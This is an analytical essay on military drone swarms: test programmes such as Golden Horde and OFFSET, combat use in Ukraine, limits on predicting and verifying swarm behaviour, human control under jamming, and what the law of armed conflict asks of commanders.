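The main account of the tests comes from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which ran the programme. On 15 December 2020, an F-16 released two of the bombs, which connected with each other and detected a GPS jammer. A mission planner had loaded target priorities beforehand. Based on these, the bombs identified that the jammer was not a top-priority target and jointly selected the two targets that were.

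The attack then failed because someone had loaded the wrong software, which kept the collaboration system's guidance commands from reaching the navigation system. Without the new target positions, the bombs flew to a preselected fail-safe location.

According to AFRL, the bombs selected the correct targets together, but the selection was not passed on correctly. Verbruggen (2021) writes in *Drone swarms* that the mission failed because "the wrong target was bombed". This is true in that the bombs did not hit the targets they had selected, but it could suggest that the selection itself was wrong.

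A failed trial is evidence against a swarm's rules only if the members carried out those rules and the group still failed. A flat battery, a delayed delivery or the wrong software can ruin a mission whatever the rules are. The Golden Horde failure is therefore not evidence against the coordination rules. It was a common-cause failure, in which a single fault kept both bombs from their intended targets.

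Two more tests followed. AFRL (2021) reports that the team corrected the software and checked it in hardware-in-the-loop simulations before the second flight. In the third test, two F-16s released the weapons at the same time (AFRL, 2021).

| Date | Bombs | New in this test | Result reported by AFRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Agreement on targets in flight | Correct agreement, but both bombs went to the fail-safe location |
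| 19 February 2021 | 4 | A target that appeared during the flight; synchronised strikes | The bombs divided several targets among themselves and struck them in a synchronised attack |
| 25 May 2021 | 6 | A new priority target sent from the ground; two bombs timed to hit one place | The test met all three of its objectives |

The second and third tests are good evidence that a small group of weapons can share out targets by radio, but weak evidence about large swarms or strong interference. The jammer in the first test was there for the seekers to find, and none of AFRL's three accounts describes an attempt to block the radio links between the weapons. AFRL also had an interest in presenting its programme well, and it called the first test a successful demonstration.

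AFRL cancelled its planned further flights with decoy missiles, including some alongside the bombs. The programme turned instead to the Colosseum, a simulation environment that pairs real weapons with virtual copies. This allows many more tests than dropping bombs from an F-16, but the results depend on how well the virtual copies match the weapons. Planned tests with real hardware and stand-in drones could reveal some of the mismatches.

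### Larger swarms and longer trials

OFFSET, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, ran a much larger experiment. The programme aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 air and ground vehicles for operations in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker, in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's swarm at the final exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. The team deployed up to 110 drones and 30 ground vehicles, and added up to 50 simulated vehicles. The swarm therefore had at most 140 real vehicles, a little over half of DARPA's upper goal.

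One commander directed the swarm through a virtual-reality display, giving high-level instructions, such as to watch a building. Software then assigned vehicles to carry them out. The commander's workload, as estimated from body-sensor data, often rose above the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander could still complete the missions.

The commander and the assigning software did most of the coordination, so the exercise tested something closer to Scharre's centralised and hierarchical models than to flocking. It showed that one person can supervise more than a hundred vehicles in a prepared exercise, but did not test whether those vehicles could have organised themselves if the commander had lost contact.

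The British Army's trials in 2026 were smaller but lasted longer. According to Dstl, soldiers completed eight weeks of experiments with eight uncrewed aircraft, mainly to explore tasks such as surveillance and reconnaissance. Saab-owned BlueBear and a consortium led by Applied Intuition supplied competing systems. The Army plans more trials through 2027.

Dstl describes the aircraft as under "collective control" but does not explain how they divided decisions among themselves. It calls the setting realistic, and its announcement mentions neither jamming nor failures. Eight weeks of use by soldiers can reveal problems that a one-day demonstration would miss, such as slow repairs or confusing displays. But without figures for losses, interventions and completed tasks, outsiders cannot tell how well the swarm worked.

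### Testing under jamming

Drone makers have had few places to test against realistic jamming. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, invited five companies to fly drones and test radios against simulated electronic warfare meant to jam both navigation and control links.

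Most of the companies had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before. Several struggled at first to follow their routes and track targets. Albon attributes some of the trouble to jamming and some to technology that was less mature than expected. Several companies had made progress by the end.

The trial shows how hard it is to identify the cause of a failure, though it concerned drones in general and does not show how a swarm would coordinate under jamming. If a drone leaves its route while a jammer is on, the cause may be the jamming or an unfinished navigation program that would have failed anyway. Flying the same route with the jammer off would help to distinguish the two. For a swarm, testers would also need to fly one drone alone, since a fault that appears only in the group suggests a problem with how the drones interact.

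Such comparisons require a place where jamming is legal. In the United States, anyone who wants to interfere with GPS or communications signals for a test must go through an approval process involving the Defense Department, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Federal Communications Commission. The Defense Innovation Unit set up a Range Strike Group in 2025 to identify these obstacles and recommend ways to give companies more access. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the Alaska trial, also wants engineers to work alongside soldiers in the field and to test "all the time".

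Until such access improves, developers will tend to test first in the conditions easiest to arrange. Verbruggen observed in 2021 that most swarm research took place in simulation or controlled laboratories, and outdoor tests usually involved a few drones, simple surroundings and help from computers on the ground. The Budapest flights and the OFFSET exercise used more than a few drones, but neither provides evidence that a large swarm could stay coordinated under sustained jamming.

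### Use in war

People claimed that swarms were being used in combat before there was evidence for it. During the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in autumn 2020, journalists and analysts often called the drones on both sides swarms. Verbruggen rejects the label because people piloted the drones remotely or programmed them in advance. These attacks were salvos, so their success or failure is not evidence for or against local rules.

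The evidence that drones coordinate is better in Ukraine, although the groups are small. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using software from a local company, Swarmer. Soldiers first used it to lay mines and later to attack Russian troops, equipment and infrastructure. One officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times.

His unit usually sent three drones, one for reconnaissance and two with small bombs. An operator chose the area to search and gave the order to attack. The reconnaissance drone mapped a route for the other two, and the drones then determined among themselves which would release its bombs and when. Other units had reportedly used up to eight drones at a time, and the company said it had tested the software with as many as 25.

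These drones coordinate more than those in a salvo, but they mainly divide a task that a person has given them, which is closer to coordination by consensus than to a Reynolds flock. This probably falls short of Bates and Quick's stricter definition, so it is consistent with their report of no true swarming anywhere.

The officer and the company are also the main sources for how well the system works. More than 100 uses suggest that soldiers found it practical, but the count doesn't show how many drones reached their targets, how many the Russians jammed or how often a person had to step in.

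Groups of three also avoid many of the problems that affect larger swarms, because they need few radio links, the drones are easier to keep apart, and an operator can follow each one. Their combat record therefore does not show whether local rules would hold a hundred drones together under fire, and no publicly documented operation in Ukraine has tested this yet.

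## How far a swarm's behaviour can be predicted

With no public combat record of a large swarm that runs on local rules, a commander who considers launching one has to rely on forecasts. These can concern three different things:

- Individual paths: where each member will go.
- Average behaviour: what the group will typically do, and how much that varies.
- Forbidden outcomes: whether the swarm can ever do something it must not do.

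A swarm can be predictable in one of these respects and unpredictable in another. Suppose 100 drones search a valley by wandering at random, each with an even chance of being in the eastern or western half at any moment. Nobody can tell where a particular drone will be in ten minutes, but about 96% of the time, between 40 and 60 drones will be in the eastern half.

At one end of the valley stands a hospital that no drone may fly over. If each drone has a 0.7% chance of straying over it during a mission, the chance that at least one does so is

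$$1-0.993^{100}\approx 0.50.$$

The commander can therefore forecast how the drones will divide between the two halves, but not whether there will be a violation at the hospital, since the chance of one is about 50%. As the swarm grows, the split becomes more predictable and a violation becomes more likely. With 400 drones, the share in the eastern half stays between 45 and 55% about 96% of the time, but the chance of a violation rises to 94%.

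### Why simple rules can be hard to forecast

Unlike the drones in this example, flocking drones react to one another, and this feedback can magnify small errors. Each drone's movement changes what its neighbours sense, and their response changes what it senses next. If a difference in position doubles every second, an uncertainty of 1 cm grows to about 10 m in ten seconds. Measuring the starting positions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten seconds.

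Thresholds also turn small differences into large ones. A drone with a radio range of 80 m receives a neighbour's signal at 79 m but not at 81 m, and losing that one link may split the flock. Swarm size can have a threshold too. Kouvaros and Lomuscio, in *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, point out that a rule might keep ten flying robots in formation but fail when an eleventh joins.

The network of neighbours changes as the drones move. When drones average their neighbours' velocities, one step for the whole group is

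$$\mathbf{v}(t+1)=P(t)\,\mathbf{v}(t),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ lists all the velocities and the matrix $P(t)$ holds the weight that each drone gives to every other. If the network never changed, $P$ would be constant, and standard algebra would give the velocities after a thousand steps directly. But a drone's neighbours depend on where the drones are, which depends on all their earlier velocities. In general, a forecaster has to work through the steps one by one.

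### How long a flock can take to settle

*The Convergence of Bird Flocking* (Chazelle, 2009) works out how long a flock can take to settle if its birds only align with one another. At each step, every bird shifts its velocity toward the velocities of all birds within a fixed distance. Other researchers had proved that such flocks settle under various conditions, but Chazelle knew of no earlier limit on how long this takes.

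The headings settle first. After at most $n^{O(n^3)}$ steps for $n$ birds, groups stop breaking up and each bird's direction is essentially fixed. (Here $O(n^3)$ means at most a constant times $n^3$.) New links can still form later, when two groups on slowly converging courses meet, and the wait for the last link can be vastly longer. Chazelle measures it with a tower of twos:

$$T(1)=2,\qquad T(h)=2^{T(h-1)}.$$

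The tower function $T$ starts with the values 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and its next value has 19,729 digits. For $n$ birds, the network always stops changing in fewer than $T(4\log_2 n)$ steps, but some starting arrangements need more than $T(\log_2(n/2))$. This lower bound would be 65,536 steps for 32 birds and the 19,729-digit number for 64. The proof assumes a large flock, so these figures only illustrate how fast the time grows.

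In Chazelle's slow example, the birds start in pairs that merge into larger and larger flocks. Two flocks on almost parallel courses take a long time to meet. Meanwhile, averaging shrinks the velocity differences within each flock roughly exponentially. The tiny differences that remain when the flocks merge determine the angle between the new flock and the next one it meets. Each wait can therefore be exponentially longer than the last. Since the flocks double in size with each merger, the number of waits grows with the logarithm of $n$.

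Chazelle writes that his bounds "obviously say nothing about physical birds in the real world". The theorem covers a worst case and does not show how likely it is. Chazelle argues that his example is not pathological, because its starting positions and velocities can be described with only a few digits per bird, but an example that is easy to describe may still be rare. The model also allows only a limited number of disturbances, which must weaken over time, whereas wind would keep pushing real drones onto new headings.

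An operator cares more about when the headings settle than about when the last link forms. Even for headings, the proven limit is $10^{1000}$ steps with ten birds and a constant of 1, which is useless for planning. A short rule does not guarantee that the swarm will settle quickly, so designers have to find typical settling times through simulation and flight tests.

### The debate over emergence

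Researchers disagree about whether the unpredictability of emergent behaviour belongs to the system or reflects what its observer doesn't know. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that it depends on the observer. They imagine six objects moving around a circle, evenly spaced and at the same speed. An observer who sees only these movements could explain them in several ways:

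| What makes the objects circle | Type of emergence | A swarm, by Vega and Nowzari's criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| They are parts of one rigid wheel | None | No |
| Outside forces or preset paths move each one separately | Nominal | No |
| Each robot turns one way if it sees another robot ahead, and the other way if not | Weak | Yes |
| Each robot runs a controller designed to form a circle around a target | Weak | No |

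Weak emergence, unlike nominal emergence, involves feedback between a system's members. Two people watching the same objects at the same moment can therefore disagree about whether the objects' behaviour is emergent. Vega and Nowzari add that a system's classification may change as people understand the system better.

Others they cite define emergence without reference to the observer's knowledge. On this view, an emergent phenomenon would occur whatever anyone knew about it. A group property that is not conceptually new compared with the parts is merely a result of them, even if it surprises an observer.

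A swarm can be hard to predict because an observer does not know its rules, or because its behaviour is hard to work out even when the rules are known. An enemy who sees six drones circling cannot tell what will happen if one is shot down. If the drones follow preset paths, the other five will carry on, but if they react to one another, the circle may change. The designer knows which is the case. However, even a designer who knows every rule may have to simulate the swarm step by step, and small errors in the starting positions may grow. This difficulty comes from the system itself, whichever definition of emergence one prefers.

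### Weapons designed around emergent behaviour

In *Forged at the Edge of Chaos* (2022), US Air Force officers Byrnes and Olson propose that weapons designers use emergence deliberately. They define an emergent function weapon as one whose military function depends on emergent behaviour. A single device would typically be useless alone, and no device's program would contain the overall function. The weapon's performance would be "only apparent at runtime", when the devices operate together in simulation or reality.

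One example is a field of thousands of small sensors, perched in treetops where possible, that detect engine exhaust. The sensors drift toward enemy vehicles without anyone planning where each one should go. Where enough of them gather, they send signals to a distant aircraft, which uses the signals to map likely targets.

Byrnes and Olson see several advantages: the devices need little power or computing capacity, the mission needs little planning, and an enemy who captures a device would find a list of unlabelled settings, with no explanation of why they work. The last advantage is limited because an enemy can exploit a weakness without understanding it. Yao and colleagues' tools found crashes by trying false positions in a simulator, and an enemy with a captured device could do something similar. The officer who has to decide whether to use the weapon would also find the unlabelled settings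 hard to interpret.

The article is a proposal and reports no trials. Byrnes and Olson warn that even successful designs will probably have "severe scope limits", working in some environments but not others. They expect most weapons to keep conventional designs. Some emergent weapons may need testing and tuning in live combat, so a force might learn their average behaviour only while an enemy is adapting to it.

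Losses could matter more for a swarm than for ordinary munitions. Byrnes and Olson compare these weapons to ants, which organise themselves only above a certain number. If a swarm needs 40 devices to function and the enemy destroys all but 35, those 35 may achieve almost nothing.

### Checking every possible run

Model checking looks for forbidden outcomes without relying on chance to produce them. A program explores every state that a mathematical model of the swarm can reach, and if it finds a forbidden one, it can print the steps that lead there. Probabilistic model checking also calculates how likely the outcome is.

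The main obstacle to prediction is the number of states. If each of 50 robots can be searching, lifting or doing one of four other things, there are about $8\times10^{38}$ combinations. When the robots are identical, a model can instead record how many are doing each thing, which leaves about 3.5 million cases, but it then no longer tracks what each robot does.

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a counting model for five robots in a mock cloakroom 3.7 m square. The robots wandered at random, avoided obstacles and moved three small platforms to a delivery area. They were supposed to stay out of a red zone in front of the fire exit and to enter an amber strip around it only one at a time.

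The team ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one, each lasting 200 seconds. They built models from the results and checked the models with a program called PRISM. The swarm broke the red-zone rule in both models and in five trials with real robots.

| Source of the data | Time with a robot in the red zone, out of 200 s |
|---|---|
| Simple simulator | about 14 s |
| Detailed simulator | 46 s |
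| Real robots | 73 s |

The simple simulator's average was too low by a factor of five, but it correctly showed that a violation could happen. Finding no violation would have been weaker evidence, even though PRISM would have searched every path in the model, because the model contained only what the simulations had produced.

The violation is unsurprising, because the robots were not programmed to avoid the exit. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding a radio beacon that the robots would stay away from. Their simple simulator assumed that robots always recognised objects correctly, and nobody tried to interfere with the swarm.

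*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a trend toward starting with a formal specification and generating a controller from it, with a guarantee on how likely the controller is to behave as required. This guarantee, too, is only as reliable as the model of the robots and their surroundings.

### Proofs for any number of members

A swarm may lose or gain members during a mission, so a proof for exactly five robots has limited value. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives a result for swarms of any size that use the alpha algorithm, which is meant to gather robots into a cluster. Under this algorithm, a robot that loses contact with the others turns around. When it regains contact, it makes a random 90-degree turn and carries on.

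Kouvaros and Lomuscio found that in any swarm of more than two robots, a robot can lose contact and never regain it. With three robots, for example, two may set off east and the third west. The third loses contact, turns around and follows the others, but never catches up because all the robots move at the same speed.

They then proved that three robots are a cutoff for this model, so the answer for three also holds for every larger swarm. Otherwise they would have had to check each size separately, and their program ran out of time at seven robots. The model assumes a five-by-five grid whose opposite edges join. Its robots move in step, sense one square away, and do not avoid collisions.

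The proof shows only that a failure is possible. If each robot picks one of four directions with equal probability, the chance that one moves in the opposite direction to all the others is 19% for three robots and about one in 14 billion for twenty. Other combinations of directions may also break contact, so the total chance of failure may be higher.

In their other paper, Kouvaros and Lomuscio look for behaviour that appears only once a swarm is large enough. They test whether the beta algorithm, another gathering rule, is certain to bring all robots into one permanent cluster. In the version they studied, no swarm of 16 or more robots is certain to form one.

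No method can answer every question about how a swarm will behave. *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring* (Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues, 2017) proves that when robots move asynchronously around a ring of any size, no algorithm can decide in every case whether their program is safe. Such an algorithm does exist if the robots move in step. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) reports a similar limit for swarms of any size whose members act partly at random, and offers a method that works in some cases.

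### What 200 successful trials show

When a swarm is too complex to model fully, testers can run it many times and count the failures. Suppose it completes 200 independent trials without one. If the chance of failure in each trial is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{200}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/200}\approx 0.015.$$

If a swarm completes 200 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1.5%, which could still mean about 15 failures in 1,000 missions. If the rate were higher, the chance of 200 trials without a failure would be less than 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 29,956. One failure in 200 trials raises the bound from 1.5% to about 2.35%.

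One flight of the whole swarm counts as one trial. Fifty drones on 200 flights provide 200 trials, not 10,000, because drones on the same flight share the weather, the software and the effects of one another's mistakes. Simulation makes 30,000 trials feasible, but these bound the failure rate of the simulated swarm, and the real swarm's rate may differ because of the reality gap.

Pacheco and colleagues ran 200 trials with real robots, and none ended in a wrong agreement. This supports an upper bound of about 1.5% on the rate of wrong agreements for the mix of attacks they tried. The bound for any single type of attack is looser because fewer trials tested it, and the trials provide no bound for attacks they did not include.

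More generally, the calculation assumes that future missions resemble the trials. Let $q_c$ be the share of missions that take place under condition $c$, and let $f_c$ be the failure rate under that condition. The overall failure rate is

$$\sum_c q_c f_c .$$

An enemy can change these shares. In the earlier spoofing example, three of 1,000 possible faults caused a crash. If testers chose faults at random, 200 trials would have a 55% chance of showing no crash. An enemy who always uses one of those three faults raises their combined share from 0.3% to 100%, so the swarm crashes every time, even though its program hasn't changed and the testers made no mistake.

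An enemy can learn from each encounter, so a hundred successful missions cannot be treated as independent trials when predicting the outcome of the next one. Testers can search for weaknesses before the enemy finds them, but if they find none, they may have used the wrong method.

### Limits that do not depend on the path

One reply to these difficulties is that a force need not predict a swarm's paths if it can limit where the drones fly, for how long and what they may do. For example, each drone could run a separate program that overrides the flocking rules near a boundary. Suppose a drone flies at up to 20 m/s, the program checks its position every half second, and the drone brakes at 4 m/s². It then needs at most

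$$20\times0.5+\frac{20^2}{2\times4}=60\ \text{m}$$

to stop. If the program starts braking 60 m inside the boundary, the drone stays inside whatever the flocking rules command. The same argument applies to every drone separately, so it holds for a swarm of any size.

A limit on flying time still holds when a spoofer falsifies a drone's position, unlike a limit on where the drone may fly. A drone with a top speed of 15 m/s and a 20-minute battery cannot get more than 18 km from its launch point in still air, whatever position its receiver gives.

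Limits on the group are harder to enforce than limits on individual robots. A cloakroom robot can obey the red-zone rule on its own. But only one robot at a time may enter the amber strip, so a robot has to check whether another is already there.

Proofs that hold for any number of members can help where a swarm's behaviour is hard to predict. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (Felli, Gianola and Montali, 2020) describes a tool that checks whether a swarm of unknown size can reach a forbidden state. In the paper's example, robots attack a position that they can reach only through one of two waypoints. The defender closes one waypoint with an electromagnetic pulse and fires a cannon at the other. If each shot destroys every robot at the waypoint, the defence works against any number of attackers. If a shot is certain to destroy only one robot, another that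 arrives with it may get through. The check doesn't require predicting which waypoint each robot will choose, but its result depends on how many robots each shot is assumed to destroy.

Such limits do not determine what the swarm does within them. A drone that stays in its area, lands on time and uses only its permitted weapon can still attack a bus instead of an army truck, so containment alone may not satisfy legal demands for predictability. A circle with a radius of 18 km covers about 1,000 square kilometres, which could include several towns. Tighter limits reduce the possible harm but give the swarm less room to do its task, and a swarm can meet every limit without doing its task at all. A fault in the override program could also let every drone that runs it cross the boundary.

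## Human control of military swarms

A commander who fixes a swarm's area and flying time before launch has exercised one kind of control. What people can do once the drones are in the air is a separate matter. A useful definition of control lists four abilities:

- setting the swarm's task and limits beforehand
- understanding its state during the mission
- changing its behaviour in time to affect the outcome
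- stopping it

A jammed link and a swarm of simple rule-followers weaken these abilities in different ways.

| Ability | When jamming cuts the link | When members follow simple local rules |
|---|---|---|
| Set the task and limits | Survives, because each drone carries its limits, though spoofing can defeat a limit on area | The commander has to express the task as weights and thresholds |
| Understand the swarm's state | The display shows old positions or none | Positions alone may not reveal whether the swarm is settling, splitting or stuck |
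| Change its behaviour in time | The order reaches nobody, or only some members | The order takes time to spread, and its effect depends on what the swarm is doing |
| Stop it | Drones that miss the order carry on | Drones that stop go on influencing those that do not |

The two problems combine when a stop order reaches only part of a swarm. Take six drones flying east with the weights used earlier (1 for the goal, 1 for cohesion, 7 for spacing). Three receive the order and hover, but continue to broadcast their positions. They now anchor the other three, much as the robots with dead motors anchored the beacon swarm. If each group is compact, the moving drones come to a halt at a distance $d$ where

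$$\frac{3d}{5}-\frac{21}{5d}=1,$$

which is about 3.6 m past the hovering ones. The order has in effect stopped all six. If the three drones instead land and switch off, they disappear from their neighbours' averages, and the other three fly on to the goal. Landing is the tidier way to stop one drone, but here it leaves half the swarm out of control.

### Orders to one drone and orders to all

*The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019) points out that a swarm is an abstraction and only its members physically exist, so an operator can change the swarm's behaviour only by changing theirs. UNIDIR considers direct control of every member counterproductive and probably impossible.

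Drawing on Kolling, Walker and colleagues' *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (2015), Verbruggen lists four ways to steer a swarm:

- Switch the members from one pre-programmed behaviour to another.
- Change a setting, such as the distance they keep from each other.
- Steer a few chosen members and let the rest respond to them.
- Alter the surroundings that the members sense, for instance with a beacon, a virtual scent trail or a simulated predator.

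Steering only a few members needs the fewest radio links, but the rest of the swarm responds slowly. Suppose five drones fly east in a row and each hears only the drones directly beside it. An operator orders drone 1, at the end of the row, to turn 90° to the north, and drone 1 holds that heading. Once a second, each of the other drones adopts the average heading of itself and its neighbours.

| Time since the order | Drone 2 has turned | Drone 3 | Drone 4 | Drone 5 |
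|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 30° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 4 s | 51° | 22° | 7° | 2° |
| 10 s | 64° | 42° | 27° | 20° |
| 51 s | 86° | 83° | 81° | 80° |

If all five drones had received the order directly, they would have turned at once. UNIDIR uses the term "ensemble-level control" for broadcasting an order to the whole group. This is much faster, but the operator's signal has to reach every drone.

The slow spread can also break the link it depends on. At 8 m/s and without a cohesion rule, drone 1 would move nearly 60 m away from drone 2 in the first ten seconds. A leader that turns gently keeps its followers but takes even longer to turn them.

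An order that spreads from one member also looks like a captured drone's false heading, so a filter such as W-MSR may discard it.

### Waiting for the swarm to settle

After ten seconds in this example, drone 5 has turned only 20°. If the operator concludes that the order has failed and sends a new one, a second change begins while the first is still spreading. Researchers use the term "neglect benevolence" for the idea that it can be better to leave a swarm alone for a while after an order.

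In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) had 21 volunteers each guide 40 simulated robots around a 100 m by 100 m area to find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, so a scattered swarm found few targets.

The main order was a heading, which each robot misread by a random amount. The robots removed most of this error by averaging their headings with their neighbours' every two seconds. Each new heading brought new errors, so the averaging had to start again.

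The volunteers worked under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, orders took ten seconds to reach the robots and the picture on the screen was ten seconds old, so an operator saw no response for 20 seconds. The third had the same delay, but the screen also showed where each robot was likely to be when a new order took effect.

| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with prediction |
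|---|---|---|---|
| Orders given | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

Connectivity here is an eigenvalue of the network's Laplacian that is zero when the swarm has split and rises as the links between its parts grow stronger. When there was a delay, operators waited to see the effect of one order before giving another, and their swarms held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for neglect benevolence.

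The evidence is indirect because the study did not instruct some volunteers to wait and others to hurry. Swarms controlled with a delay were better connected but found fewer targets, so cohesion did not make up for steering with old information. With the predictive display, delayed swarms found nearly as many targets as swarms without a delay.

Orders could also interfere with each other. Operators could switch on rules that spaced the robots out and pulled stragglers in. But the robots judged their neighbours' headings by watching them move, so they could misjudge the heading of a robot that was correcting its spacing. Operators who switched these rules on after most of their heading orders had better-connected swarms, but their swarms' headings were further from those ordered.

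The later paper *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* formally defined the idea and examined how to calculate the best waiting time. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, found that people could learn to time their orders almost optimally, and that displays of the quantities the swarm was converging on helped. In *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013), some human steering helped in simulated environments with many obstacles and narrow passages, but beyond a certain point more steering made the results worse.

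When an officer has just learned that the target is a school, a stop order cannot wait for the swarm to settle. So designers have to make sure the order works from any state the swarm might be in.

### Earlier warnings and what has changed since

Verbruggen's 2019 paper describes four kinds of obstacle to human control: operator workload, interface design, broken communications, and the inherent unpredictability of some swarms. UNIDIR's 2020 brief separates three questions that discussions of control often mix: what people tell a swarm to do, how the tasks reach its members, and how the members coordinate to carry them out. A person may give a clear command and still have little influence over how the members coordinate. UNIDIR found few studies of how to design these relationships and no military swarm that had reached operational use.

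Verbruggen expected operational swarms to be "still a few decades away", but by 2025 Ukrainian units were using groups of about three coordinating drones in combat. Groups that small avoid most of the problems she describes.

The load on operators has probably eased the most, because software such as the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator and the system used in the OFFSET exercise lets one person assign tasks to many vehicles. This is different from steering a large swarm whose members follow simple rules.

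Progress on interfaces is less evident. Verbruggen reports that operators tend to judge a swarm by how it looks, which is a poor guide to its performance. Imran and colleagues' 2026 survey of theatre audiences is consistent with this, since spectators interpreted similar programs differently on different robots. An opponent has even less information. Verbruggen warns that they may be unable to tell a reconnaissance swarm from an armed one, so even an unarmed swarm that strays across a border could start a fight.

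Recent work on communications has improved swarms' autonomy more than commanders' control over them. Several designs from 2026 let drones navigate and avoid each other with little or no radio contact. Such a swarm can keep flying through heavy jamming, but nobody can call it back while the jamming lasts.

As for unpredictability, some recent learned policies make typical performance more consistent across conditions, but they don't rule out a forbidden outcome.

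### What each remedy gives up

| Remedy | Does it work without a link? | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Preset plays | Yes, but nobody can order a switch | Freedom to do something the designers did not foresee |
| Hierarchical command | Only within groups that can still hear their leader | Independence from a few important members |
| Limits on area and time | Yes | Reach and endurance |
| Human approval of each attack | No attack can take place | Speed, and the ability to fight through jamming |
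| A default action after loss of contact | Yes, this is its purpose | Secrecy about what jamming will achieve |

Verbruggen expected "playbooks" of preset plays, like those of the Golden Horde bombs, to become the usual way to control swarms in battle. Testers can examine each play separately, which is an advantage over letting behaviour emerge freely. However, she notes that a playbook reflects its designers' intentions rather than the operator's.

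She illustrates the difference with two American air defence systems. Commanders of the naval system Aegis write a set of rules for each mission, while operators of the land-based Patriot choose from pre-programmed modes and have much less room to adapt them. Testing every play also does not test the switches between plays. A book of ten plays allows 90 switches, and each could begin while the drones are still scattered by the previous switch.

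Hierarchical command gives an operator fewer drones to watch. With one leader for every nine followers, a swarm of 100 has ten leaders, and the operator can deal with just those ten. But if a leader is lost, its nine followers have no orders until another takes over. Verbruggen adds that reports passing up through several layers arrive late.

Limits on area and time apply to each drone separately, but a limit on the number of attacks applies to the whole swarm. Suppose a swarm may attack five times and its members keep a shared count. If a jammer splits the swarm in two before the first attack, each half can attack five times, for a total of ten. The designers could instead give five of the drones permission to attack once each. The swarm could then never exceed the limit, but if one of those drones were shot down before it attacked, the swarm would lose one of its permitted attacks.

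Human approval is the only remedy in the table that requires a person to judge a target before the swarm strikes it. It works well when targets are few. If 30 drones each report a target within the same minute, and the operator needs 20 seconds for each, the last decision comes ten minutes later. An operator under that pressure may start approving reports without examining them, which Verbruggen describes as working on "mental autopilot". Approval then gives the operator little control.

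### Continue or abort

Every swarm that might lose contact with its operators needs a default action. In war, an enemy that knows the default may cut contact when that action would help it most. A default chosen to do the least harm on average, on the assumption that contact is lost by accident, may therefore do more harm than its designer expected.

If drones abort by default when they lose contact with their operators, an enemy who learns this can stop every mission by jamming, even if contact rarely fails by accident. Each way of aborting is also risky. Drones that fly home may lead the enemy to their launch site, drones that land can be captured, and drones that hover soon run out of power.

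If a swarm is set to continue its attack when it loses contact, jamming cannot stop it, but it prevents the commander from correcting a mistake. Suppose drones are on their way to attack military trucks on a bridge when an observer reports that refugees have started to cross. The commander tries to cancel the attack, but a jammer meant to protect the trucks blocks the order, even if the enemy never intended this. An enemy could also do it deliberately, by luring a swarm with decoys and then cutting the link before anyone can intervene.

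Flocking rules add a further problem if only some of the drones lose contact. If three of the six drones in the earlier example turn for home and three carry on, each group's cohesion rule pulls it toward the other group. With the same weights, this pull cancels each group's attraction to its own goal when the groups are 3.6 m apart, so the whole swarm hovers between the two goals and carries out neither default.

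A designer can choose a compromise as the default for drones that lose their link to human operators. The drones might keep searching but attack only if a person has approved the target within the last 30 seconds. This limits how long the situation has to change after approval, though a truck at 20 m/s covers 600 m in that time. A jammer can still prevent attacks by blocking new approvals.

The better default therefore depends on whom a mistaken attack could hit. A commander might accept a swarm that continues its mission against warships far from any civilian traffic, but over a town, losing the mission usually does less harm than a mistaken attack.

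### What the law asks of a commander

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other. Al-Monitor (2026) notes that it places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. Three of its rules matter most here:

- Distinction: attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.
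- Precautions: they must take feasible steps to protect civilians.

*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. In a debate recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with no official status, Singapore's delegate said that the legal standard is forward-looking and does not require perfect prediction. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and monitors international humanitarian law, said that people need not directly control the weapon but must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. To do so, they must be able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects.

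A commander can launch a swarm without knowing each drone's path, but knowing only the swarm's average behaviour is not enough. Suppose two swarms each kill an average of one civilian per mission. One kills one civilian on every mission, while the other harms nobody on 99 missions and kills 100 people on the next. The commander has to judge each attack, and so needs to know what could cause mass civilian deaths on this mission.

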